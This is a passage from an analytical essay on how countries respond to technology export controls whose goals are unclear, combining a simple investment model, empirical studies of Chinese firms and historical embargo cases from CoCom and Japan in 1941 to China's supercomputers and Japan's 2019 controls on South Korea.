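Stockpiling makes sense under a delay because the target only has to cover a limited period. It makes little sense under a fixed lag because the chips the target may legally buy keep improving. If frontier chip performance doubles every two years, the chips a target hoards today will be half as good as the ones it may legally buy in two years.

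Bargaining and retaliation work only if the restrictor would trade the restriction for something else. China's limits on rare earth exports, for example, make it more expensive for Washington to continue its controls. A restrictor determined to deny the technology might accept the expense and treat the threat as another reason to withhold it.

More efficient software helps the target whatever the goal of the restrictions, because it also gets more out of any chips the target can buy later. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe in *Whack-a-Chip* how the Chinese company Tencent built its Hunyuan-Large model using Nvidia's H20 chip, which needed no export licence at the time. They argue that such efficiency gains have eroded the American lead. That is true only as long as American developers, who have better chips, do not get the same gains from the same methods.

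Targets usually combine responses, so any one response is weak evidence of how long they expect the restrictions to last. For example, a target that expects permanent denial still needs a stockpile to use until its own factories open.

### When a domestic programme pays

Suppose a target looks ten years ahead. It would lose 10 units a year under permanent denial, 4 a year under a fixed lag, and 10 a year for three years under a three-year delay. A domestic programme costs 25 units and takes four years to build, so it can help only in the last six years, when it removes 80 percent of any remaining loss.

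| Goal | Loss over ten years without the programme | What the programme saves |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent denial | 100 | 6 × 8 = 48 |
| Fixed lag | 40 | 6 × 3.2 = 19.2 |
| Three-year delay | 30 | 0 |

A target that knew the restrictor's goal would build only if that goal were permanent denial. A target that is unsure can weight the saving under each goal by how likely it thinks that goal is, so its expected saving is 48 times the probability of denial plus 19.2 times the probability of a lag. The beliefs below come from the earlier example, in which a restrictor tightens its controls and then loosens them.

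| Stage | Denial | Lag | Delay | Expected saving | Build for 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 22.4 | No |
| After the tightening | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 28.8 | Yes |
| After the loosening, at face value | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 16.5 | No |
| After the loosening, if it may be a bid for dependence | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 31.9 | Yes |

At the start, goal ambiguity helps a restrictor that secretly wants denial, because the target would build a programme if it knew that goal. After the tightening, ambiguity hurts a restrictor that only wants a lag, because the target builds a programme it would not have wanted if it had known this.

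Calling a restriction temporary also gives the target only limited reassurance. If the delay lasts T years, and T is more than four, the programme has T − 4 useful years, worth 8 each. The programme is worth building once the delay exceeds about seven years, so a target that expects an eight-year delay should build just as it would under denial.

The target might also wait for better evidence. After the tightening, building at once yields an expected gain of 3.8 (28.8 minus 25). If the target expected to learn the goal for certain within a year, it could wait and build only if it faced denial. Starting a year late would cut the saving under denial to 40, so the expected gain from waiting would be 0.53 × (40 − 25), or about 7.9, which is better than building at once. But if the target learned nothing new during the year, the expected saving would have dropped to 24, and the programme would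 no longer be worth building. A restrictor that wants the target to hold off therefore needs to clear up the ambiguity soon.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. The loss under denial should grow as the frontier moves, which would favour building, but the programme might also fail, which would favour waiting.

### Why easing may come too late

Now suppose the target starts to build after the tightening and has spent 20 by the time the restrictor loosens its controls. The target believes the concession is sincere, so its expected saving falls to 16.5. That is too little to justify starting a programme that costs 25. But the target cannot recover the 20 it has spent, and the saving exceeds the remaining 5, so it finishes the programme.

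With these numbers, the target continues the programme once it has spent more than 8.5, about a third of the total. If the target had 5 left to pay, the restrictor would have to bring its expected saving below 5 to make it abandon the programme. If a three-year delay were the only alternative to denial, the target's belief in denial would have to fall to about 10 percent. A target may therefore continue its programme after a restriction is reversed, even when it believes the restrictor.

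Planned spending on new projects is a better guide to whether a concession has worked than construction already under way, because a concession can still stop factories that have not been started. Smuggling should also decline fairly quickly once legal sales resume, unless buyers doubt that the sales will last.

### Expectations of future trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland gives expectations a similar role in decisions about war. Liberals usually argue that trade makes war less likely because war would destroy the trade, while realists reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable and may lead it to fight. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that both can be right because a state's expectations of future trade determine whether it sees interdependence as a benefit or a danger, as Snyder (2015) explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*.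 A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to stay at peace, even if current trade is modest. One that expects to lose access, as Japan did in 1941, may find war more attractive, even if it is still trading.

Copeland also describes a "trade-security spiral", in which doubts about a partner's reliability lead states to reduce their dependence on each other. Each reduction makes the other side more doubtful about future trade. A target that funds its own chip production because it expects a cutoff would fit the start of this spiral.

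Copeland tests the theory on 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991 and finds support in 86.7 percent of them. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), Benjamin Fordham objects that the cases include only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, and omit peaceful relationships such as that between the United States and Britain after 1896. This gap is serious for technology restrictions, because the most common response to pessimistic expectations may be to build substitutes and avoid a crisis, and the sample would exclude such cases.

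Patrick Shea, another reviewer, worries that Copeland never settles how far ahead states look. In the investment model, a target certain of permanent denial would save 24 if it looked seven years ahead, just less than the 25 it would have to spend, but 32 if it looked eight years ahead. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the restrictor's goal and still make opposite decisions because one looks further ahead.

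### Suppliers that cannot promise restraint

Economists have reached a related result without any crisis or war. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country that controls an input other countries want. The model has three stages:

1. Every government decides whether to subsidize a domestic alternative and whether to discourage its companies from using the dominant country's product. It cannot change these policies later.
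2. The dominant country demands payments or concessions from foreign companies and threatens to cut off any that refuse.
3. Companies that accept the demands produce with the input, and the rest produce without it.

Suppose a company would earn 10 with the input and 6 without it. The dominant country can demand up to 4, leaving the company with the 6 it would earn without the input. If the company's government improves the domestic alternative until the company could earn 8 without the input, the dominant country can demand only 2. The government therefore gains by improving the alternative, even if its companies continue to buy abroad.

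In the basic version of the model, every government goes further and bans the foreign product altogether, because any use of it makes the domestic alternative less productive. Everyone ends up worse off than without coercion, including the dominant country, which loses its customers. Clayton and colleagues call this complete separation an extreme result, and in their general model countries only tend towards it.

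The dominant country can do better by limiting itself in advance. In the example, if it could bind itself to take no more than 1, the company would keep 9 by buying, more than the 8 it could earn alone. The company's government would have less reason to cut the tie, and the dominant country would collect 1 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a strict enough limit leaves both sides better off than no limit. They see international organizations partly as a way for powerful countries to make such promises.

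The theory fits a restrictor that wants leverage or dependence and so has to keep selling, but not one that wants permanent denial, which would gain nothing by attracting customers. A target that cannot tell these goals apart, however, has reason to build an alternative in either case.

How much alternative supply the target needs is a separate question. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the idea that a country's dependence on a trade relationship is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the relationship ended. Most later researchers measured trade flows instead, which can make a country look dependent on goods it could easily replace.

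Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, give a formula for the loss a supplier can threaten. In simplified form, it is proportional to:

s × 1/(σ − 1) × −ln(1 − ω)

Here s is the share of the target's spending that goes to the input, σ measures how easily buyers can switch to other products, and ω is the share of the input that the supplier controls. The last term drops by about 1.1 when ω falls from 95 to 85 percent, but by only about 0.18 when ω falls from 50 to 40 percent. The first alternative suppliers therefore reduce the threat the most, and a target may gain a lot of safety from a domestic industry that is still small. But the calculation applies to each input separately, so a good supply of domestic etching machines does not help a factory that cannot get lithography machines.

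### What companies did after controls

Researchers have tested whether controls lead companies to innovate, mostly by comparing affected Chinese companies with similar ones over time. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest design. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. Officials dropped 18 of the draft rule's 77 product categories after a review. Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported products in the 59 remaining categories with those that had imported only the dropped products.

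The controlled group's imports of those products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and their total imports of them fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries did not fill the gap. These companies' spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patenting stayed higher for at least six years. Domestic suppliers of the controlled products filed 361 percent more patents related to those products.

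That last figure sounds large because the starting point was very low. The increase was 0.07 patents per company a year. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the patent results held, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Officials also considered whether other countries sold a product when deciding whether to drop it, so the choice was not random. Sales at the companies affected by the controls fell by 3.4 percent.

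Studies have found different effects of the Entity List on R&D. Zhang et al. (2025) studied companies on China's stock markets from 2017 to 2022 and found that patent applications and R&D rose after companies were added to the list. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also matched companies on the list with similar ones, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in R&D.

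In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) followed 182 listed companies in a worldwide patent database and found that both the number and the quality of their patents fell. Companies that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Companies with more patents to begin with saw smaller declines, and companies in fields that supply sanctioned companies with technology patented slightly more.

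Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers counted. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a simpler kind of patent that the United States does not grant, while Cao and colleagues left them out. The restrictions also differ. A product ban leaves a company's research partnerships intact and gives it a specific input to replace, but an Entity List entry can end the partnerships too. This difference would explain why Liu and Cao reached opposite results, but not why Zhang found an increase after listings.

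Listing seems to make companies smaller. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that it cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, with no significant effect on solvency. They had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies, and they needed at least three years of accounts after listing, so any company that closed quickly would be missing. Some of the lost revenue may also have moved to related companies that were not on the list, which the data cannot show. A company that has lost more than half its revenue can hardly fund a long research programme alone, so the government's beliefs about how long the restrictions will last may matter more than the company's.

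*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that in fields under US restrictions, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to other fields. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents overseas, perhaps because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to.

Clayton, Coppola and colleagues used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, counting a response only if the company itself attributed it to the policy. Being targeted by export controls had close to no effect on the probability that companies outside China reported more R&D, but the effect was 24 to 30 percentage points larger for Chinese companies. Chinese companies may have political reasons to tell investors that they are working on substitutes, but the researchers found similar results in reports by outside analysts.

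### Stockpiles and purchases

Chinese chipmakers also bought a lot of foreign equipment while they could. Che reported in *Tech war* early in 2023 that they were rushing to buy machines and spare parts before the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on tighter limits. In the third quarter, China's imports of chipmaking equipment were 93 percent higher than a year earlier, and imports of lithography equipment nearly quadrupled, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). Equipment imports in October came to $4.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, the South China Morning Post reported. New US rules announced that month took effect a month later, which gave buyers time to act.

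TechNode puts the wait between order and delivery at six months to a year, so companies may have ordered some of the third-quarter machines before the October 2022 controls. Imports for all of 2023 rose by only 14 percent, to almost $40 billion, according to *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports* (Tsui, 2024). Much of the late surge may therefore have been a change in timing.

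The rush also does not show that buyers expected a delay rather than permanent denial. Companies run down a stock of chips, but they can use chipmaking machines to start a domestic industry. Buying lithography machines therefore makes as much sense for a company that expects the rules to be permanent as for one that expects them to ease in three years.

Chinese companies stocked up on foreign chipmaking machines while also replacing them with domestic ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers. China bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading foreign suppliers in 2024, but Chinese toolmakers also gained, reaching 21 percent of the Chinese market by the second quarter of 2025,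 according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

Purchases of older, widely available chips may be better evidence of what buyers expect. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies are buying more of these chips from domestic suppliers, partly as a hedge against future controls. The United States still allows most exports of these chips to China, so buyers who switch for this reason are reacting to a restriction that does not exist yet. However, Chinese capacity for such chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, so plentiful domestic supply probably explains some of the shift.

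None of these studies measures how long companies or officials expected a control to last. The nearest result comes from an earlier version of *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025), which found that companies respond differently to policies already in force and to threats of future ones. The questions the researchers describe cover who applied the pressure, whether it was current or threatened, and how the company reacted, but not how long it was expected to last. The other studies compare affected companies with unaffected ones, so they can estimate the average reaction to a control but cannot separate companies that expected it to end from those that did not.

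The US rule on companies half-owned by firms on the Entity List offers a possible test of whether beliefs about duration matter. Officials have suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, after one extension, so the companies it covers know when it may return, while companies already on the list have no such date. If these beliefs matter, the half-owned companies should rush to buy from abroad before the suspension ends and spend less on substitutes than similar companies already on the list.

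## Past technology embargoes with unclear goals

Historians of older embargoes can read in the archives what officials in the restricting government told one another and, less often, what leaders on the other side believed those officials wanted. In several cases, the restricting government had not settled on a goal.

### CoCom's competing aims

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. It started work around the beginning of 1950 and disbanded in 1994. CoCom never had a treaty, because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against communist countries. Its delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods. By 1951, according to a draft policy by the National Security Council staff, there were two main lists, one of goods that members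 had agreed not to sell to the bloc at all and one of goods they would sell only in limited quantities.

In the same draft, Washington also proposed pressing Western Europe to lengthen both lists, refusing some American goods to allies that would not promise to keep them from the bloc, and considering whether to buy up strategic materials so that Moscow could not. *Cold Economic Warfare*, Førland's book on CoCom's early years, connects the lists' growth after the Korean War began to pressure from Congress and the Commerce Department.

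On 4 June 1953 President Eisenhower's advisers put four trade policies to him. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), Eisenhower thought the main question was which side gained more from the trade. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to keep the embargo on China because it seemed to be hurting, and because it would be one of the few forms of pressure left once the fighting in Korea stopped. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey thought some trade with the East was impossible to stop. The acting commerce secretary worried that easing the controls then would look like weakness. The council left the China policy unchanged and moved towards the allies' position on trade with the rest of the communist bloc.

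The policy that Eisenhower approved in July had five objectives for the Soviet bloc outside China, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Officials were to limit exports that added to the bloc's war potential, get the greatest net security advantage from whatever trade took place, reduce the West's reliance on that trade, strengthen Western unity, and weaken the bloc's unity "through skillful flexibility in applying controls". Limiting war potential calls for a strategic embargo with no end date, while weakening the bloc's unity calls for controls that officials can use as leverage by easing them for one country and keeping them for another, as they did for Poland a few years later. Even a Soviet analyst with a copy of the policy could not have worked out from it why a particular machine tool was on the list.

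American officials did not always agree on what the existing policy was, let alone its purpose. In the US State Department's *Review of Economic Defense Policy*, written to prepare for the 1953 discussion, officials who wanted a harder line on China, and had been working to eliminate trade with it, doubted that the four-option study had described current China policy accurately.

Western European governments kept trading with the East, and Førland suggests that they feared the political and economic repercussions of stopping. Dulles admitted in 1953 that Washington had kept its allies compliant by threatening to cut their aid, and that this threat was losing force as the aid shrank. By early 1958 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, was telling Dulles that trying to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a powerful industrial state was out of date because it already was one. During the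 1960s the members settled on a narrow embargo on militarily significant goods, which Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) judges to have worked reasonably well.

Historians still disagree about what Cold War export controls were for. Mario Daniels and John Krige think that controlling knowledge was a central aim, a view that *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024) tests against the British experience. Milward (2002), reviewing the book *The Economic Cold War*, called "economic warfare" an exaggerated name for an embargo on strategic goods. *The Search for Balance* describes the controls as the way American officials put vague ideas such as containment and détente into practice. *The American Way of Economic Warfare* uses the term "economic warfare" more broadly than Milward does. It includes even the opening of trade, since officials hoped, among other things, that trade would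 draw Eastern Europe away from Moscow. Soviet planners did not have the records that historians now use, so they were probably no more certain of the controls' purpose.

### Lists that grew

In the 1970s American officials came to worry less about finished goods, such as computers and trucks, and more about the knowledge needed to make them. The Bucy Report of 1976, written for the Pentagon, argued for this shift, and the Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Officials could at least try to establish whether a computer's buyer was civilian or military, but know-how could be used in both kinds of factory. The Bucy Report also favoured controlling computers in widespread commercial use because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology, reasoning that would make almost anything modern dangerous to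 sell.

Presidents also used the controls to react to Soviet behaviour. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Carter and Reagan tightened them over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland, while State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease them to encourage arms control. Carter's advisers called this approach "conditioned flexibility". Companies with contracts to honour complained of "light switch" diplomacy.

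After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions that restricted American equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. It later extended them to foreign companies that used American technology. European governments in CoCom told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

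Moscow could have read the tightening of export controls after 1979 as a temporary punishment, an attempt to win concessions on Afghanistan or Poland, or an attempt to hold back the whole Soviet economy. American officials supported each of these aims at one time or another. The earlier loosening was just as hard to interpret. During détente in the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions to the control lists each year, and the United States was among the most active applicants.

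### What Moscow said and did

In public, Soviet leaders gave the controls the most hostile interpretation. Stalin wrote in 1952 that the United States, Britain and France had blockaded the socialist countries, "thinking thereby to strangle them", but had only strengthened a separate socialist market. This was propaganda as well as analysis, so it is weak evidence of what he believed. A later private remark suggests that Soviet commanders took the technology gap very seriously. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* recounts that in 1983 the chief of the general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, told the American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb that the West had in effect won the Cold War. But Ogarkov was talking about the gap, not about why the West restricted its exports.

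The Soviet Union's actions are much better documented. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, set up a department in 1963 to acquire Western technology. A KGB source code-named Farewell later gave Western intelligence a large set of that department's papers. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two separate programmes.

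The first Soviet collection program served weapons designers. They sent requests for particular machines or documents to the Military Industrial Commission, the most powerful body in Soviet defense production, which passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, and the collectors satisfied more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980. Most of the roughly 100,000 documents they gathered each year were unclassified. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development.

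In the second programme, the Ministry of Foreign Trade bought machinery in bulk to equip factories, much of it through middlemen who lied about where it was going. One of them, the West German Richard Mueller, used more than 75 firms. In 1983 he tried to divert seven advanced American computers to the Soviet Union, but Swedish and West German authorities seized many of the parts on the way. Over about a decade the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making chips.

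Until 1980, the Soviets legally bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon that chipmakers use. After Western governments restricted it, the Soviets kept getting it through third parties, so the restrictions changed how they bought silicon but did not end their reliance on foreign suppliers.

Soviet demand for Western technology seems to have depended more on the technology gap than on how hostile the controls looked. Collection requests kept growing by about 15 percent a year in the 1970s, even though CoCom members were granting many exceptions. Collectors satisfied about 50 percent more requests in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s. Tighter controls could explain that rise, but not the growth in requests during détente.

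### Measuring the lead in years

American officials often expressed the effect of the controls as a lead in years. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In 1985, the Defense Department reported that the lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, and blamed Soviet acquisitions of Western technology. If both figures for the 1970s are right, they must measure different things.

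The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the American lead by comparing the dates on which the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered civilian products that did the same job. Its analysts thought the lead would be at least several years longer if they could also count how many units each country made and how well the units worked. An earlier CIA estimate, in *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, covered technology for future weapons.

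| Source of the estimate | Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| US Department of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years |
| US Department of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1980s | 4 to 6 years |
| CIA, 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, but up to 15 in some areas of computing |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
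| CIA, 1985 | Mainframe computers | 7 to 8 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Magnetic disk storage | About 10 years |

The two 1985 papers gave opposite impressions. The Defense Department stressed how much the lead had shrunk and called for tighter controls. The CIA expected the American lead in computers to grow slightly for the rest of the decade, and subtitled its paper "Little Prospect for Catching Up". The papers conflict less than they seem to, because the Defense Department also expected the gap in microelectronics to widen again once chips had too many connections to copy. Still, an official in 1985 could have cited a government figure to argue either that the controls were failing or that they were hardly needed.

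None of these figures isolates the effect of CoCom. In a study of Soviet imports of Western technology, the economist Philip Hanson concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

### Why copying did not close the gap

Soviet engineers based most of their microprocessors on American ones. They adapted Intel's 8080A chip and even kept its part number. Their main line of large computers, the Ryad series, followed IBM's System/360 and System/370, each about seven or eight years after the original. The historian Chris Miller points out that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

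Factories also struggled to use what they had. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory in Yerevan from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, an early form of data storage. The company handed it over in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months. The equipment was fine, but the Soviet metal was too poor. Minicomputer production had similar problems with yields and reliability. A Kiev factory expected to make about 1,500 of the main Soviet model in 1981. That model copied machines made by the American company DEC, almost 100,000 of which were in use worldwide by the end of that year.

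The CIA blamed the Soviet system for most of this. The system rewarded managers for meeting production quotas but not for taking risks with new technology. Secrecy kept engineers from learning which problems others had already solved, and institutes designed machines that factories could not build. Officials also feared that computers in too many hands would weaken the state's control of information. CoCom caused none of these problems, and Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself."

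Soviet collectors could satisfy only about a third of their requests for Western technology in a given year, which the Defense Department took as a sign that export controls and Western security were having some effect. Stolen machines also came without spare parts or engineers to install them, which would have hurt an economy that was bad at absorbing technology more than most.

The Soviet decision to copy IBM is also hard to explain as a response to CoCom. According to Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis, the Soviet leadership decided in 1967 to import foreign computers as part of an ambitious plan to start mass production, because Soviet factories were struggling to produce advanced technology at scale. Copying IBM also let the Soviets avoid most of the work of writing software. A government that expected total, permanent denial would have been reckless to build its computer industry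 on American designs. Soviet leaders may have thought that American policy would relax, or they may have trusted their spies.

### The harsher embargo on China

The American purpose for trade controls on China changed several times. According to ChinaTalk, the 1949 policy was to keep controls light so that China would trade with the West and drift away from Moscow. The United States imposed a complete embargo in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War, and in 1952 its CoCom partners adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. The 1953 policy justified the difference by calling China "a military aggressor", which suggests punishment, while Dulles wanted the controls to put pressure on China to negotiate. By June 1957, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the extra controls served "to retard" China's industrial growth, the allies had already begun to abandon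 them.

Under the embargo, China's trade with non-communist countries fell from 71 percent of its total in 1950 to 26 percent in 1954. China turned to the Soviet Union, which supported 166 industrial projects between 1953 and 1957 but delayed military equipment and vetoed some of the factories China wanted. This experience led Chinese leaders to distrust Soviet suppliers as well, and by October 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai was telling colleagues to give up "the illusion of relying" on Soviet aid.

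The embargo was only one reason China turned to Moscow. Mao Zedong announced in the summer of 1949, before CoCom existed, that China would lean to the Soviet side, and a year later China was fighting the United States. The Soviet share of Chinese trade then dropped from about 55 percent in 1952 to 1 percent in 1970, mainly because the two governments fell out, although the American embargo stayed in place throughout.

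### Japan in 1941

In 1940 the United States restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan, which had been at war in China since 1937. It kept selling ordinary oil, because President Roosevelt feared that a cutoff would drive Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. American companies supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed a licence to spend its dollars. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps.

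The freeze did not prohibit oil sales. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, recorded in his diary that Roosevelt preferred to put a noose around Japan's neck and tug on it from time to time, a strategy that required some oil to keep flowing. American officials drew up rules that would have let Japan buy lower grades of oil in the quantities it had bought before the war in China. But a committee where Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, had the most influence never released the money to pay for the oil. Roosevelt was away for part of August, meeting Winston Churchill off Newfoundland. By early September, Roosevelt and Secretary of State Cordell Hull had learned that no oil was leaving for Japan, and they let the ban stand, partly because easing it would have looked like a retreat.

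Historians still dispute how far Roosevelt intended this. Jonathan Utley, in *Going to War with Japan* (1985), argues that officials below the president turned a flexible measure into a total one. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), sees a more deliberate policy by Roosevelt to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union during the German invasion. On either account, nobody told Tokyo what the freeze was supposed to achieve or how much oil it could expect.

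Japanese leaders treated the halt in US oil shipments as a complete embargo. At the end of July 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that the oil reserves would last about two years, or a year and a half in wartime. Japan would use up its stocks at the same rate whether Acheson or Roosevelt had stopped the oil. If war came, each month of delay would leave Japan weaker and the US Navy stronger. On 6 September an imperial conference resolved to finish preparing for war by late October, and to decide on war if negotiations had made no progress by early October.

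In November 1941, American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have restored some oil sales for civilian use. Hull dropped it and on 26 November gave Japan's envoys terms that included withdrawing from China. Japan's attack fleet had already sailed. An August offer of limited oil sales might have tested whether Japan would wait.

However, the freeze was far from the only cause of the war. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, another imperial conference had decided to advance into Southeast Asia even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan's leaders had also refused for years to give up their conquests in China, the main American demand. The embargo probably did more to determine when the war began than to create the conflict. The deadline in Nagano's figures fits Copeland's argument about trade expectations well.

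### Large computers for France

In the mid-1960s the United States refused licences to sell its most powerful computers, including Control Data's 6600, to France's atomic energy commission. The aim was fairly narrow. American policy was to give no help to France's nuclear forces, and France was developing a hydrogen bomb and had refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Washington was willing to sell large computers to French users whose work was unrelated to weapons.

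President de Gaulle's government saw a broader threat in the possibility that an American decision could stop any French programme that relied on American machines. In July 1966 it approved the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a national computer industry. The plan merged several smaller companies into a new one, CII, and created a research institute now called Inria. France tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968 despite the embargo.

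The refusal gave the plan's supporters a good argument, but they also had commercial ones. General Electric had bought a controlling stake in France's leading computer company, Machines Bull, in 1964, and IBM dominated the European market. CII's products also fit a commercial motive better than a military one. It made medium-sized computers for offices and laboratories, and its early flagship was an American design built under licence. A government concerned mainly about its nuclear weapons programme would have started with a very large scientific computer. CII always depended on state subsidies, and in 1976 it merged with a partly American-owned rival.

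### India's supercomputers and rocket engines

India asked the United States for a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that it would also help India design nuclear weapons and missiles. After long negotiations, they approved a less powerful model than India wanted, for use by the weather service under monitoring. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* describes the same conflict between promoting exports and preventing proliferation after the Cold War.

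In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a supercomputer domestically, and it produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Indians often cite the PARAM as proof that denial backfires, but its processors came from the British company Inmos. India replaced an American supplier with a European one and did the hard work of linking the chips together itself. Parallel machines made from many cheap processors were also becoming popular at the time, including in countries that could buy a Cray.

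The rocket case was harder on India. In 1991 its space agency agreed to buy engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both agencies, arguing that the sale broke an international agreement on missile technology. Many Indian officials suspected a commercial motive, since an American company had competed for the contract and liquid hydrogen is a poor fuel for missiles that must stand ready to launch. The sanctions were set to last two years, but in 1993 Russia agreed under American pressure to sell finished engines without the technology to make them, and that restriction had no end date.

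India started its own engine programme in 1994. The first flight of the home-built stage failed in 2010, and the next one succeeded in January 2014. India had asked for the technology because it already wanted to make these engines before the sanctions, so the denial probably changed how it developed them and how long that took. In the meantime it flew the Russian engines, which partly protected it from delays.

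### Processors for Chinese supercomputers in 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, because it believed they used their machines for work on nuclear explosives. The department also refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. The stated purpose was to keep the chips from weapons designers, but many people in China suspected that Washington also wanted to take back first place in the supercomputer rankings.

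Sixteen months later the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with Chinese processors, took first place with almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2. The dates do not support the claim, often made by commentators, that it was the result of the ban, because processors take years to design and the same family of Chinese chips had already powered a supercomputer in 2011. Tianhe-2 is a better example of a response. The university developed its own accelerator chips to replace the ones Intel could not deliver, and the upgraded machine was running by 2018, although the designers had begun related work before the ban.

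Lind and Mastanduno report that the university also kept buying American chips, evading the ban to obtain Intel's Xeon processors for its supercomputers. They quote Gregory Allen, who called the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies. So at least one target of the ban was evading it while supposedly being spurred to replace the banned chips.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

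On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimide. Japanese companies made most of the world's supply. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Japan officially cited weak South Korean export controls and a loss of trust between the governments. People in Seoul widely saw the restrictions as retaliation for a 2018 ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War.

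Japan required licences for the exports but did not ban them, and it approved the first shipments within weeks. But a delayed licence could have halted factories that kept only small stocks. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, threatened to end an agreement on sharing military intelligence, and put trillions of won into domestic materials and equipment. Many South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods.

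The results varied by chemical. South Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell steeply and stayed low, because local companies could already purify it and mainly needed the chipmakers' approval. The most advanced photoresists still came largely from Japanese companies. South Koreans held the same beliefs about Japan's motives for both products, so the difference came from how hard each was to replace.

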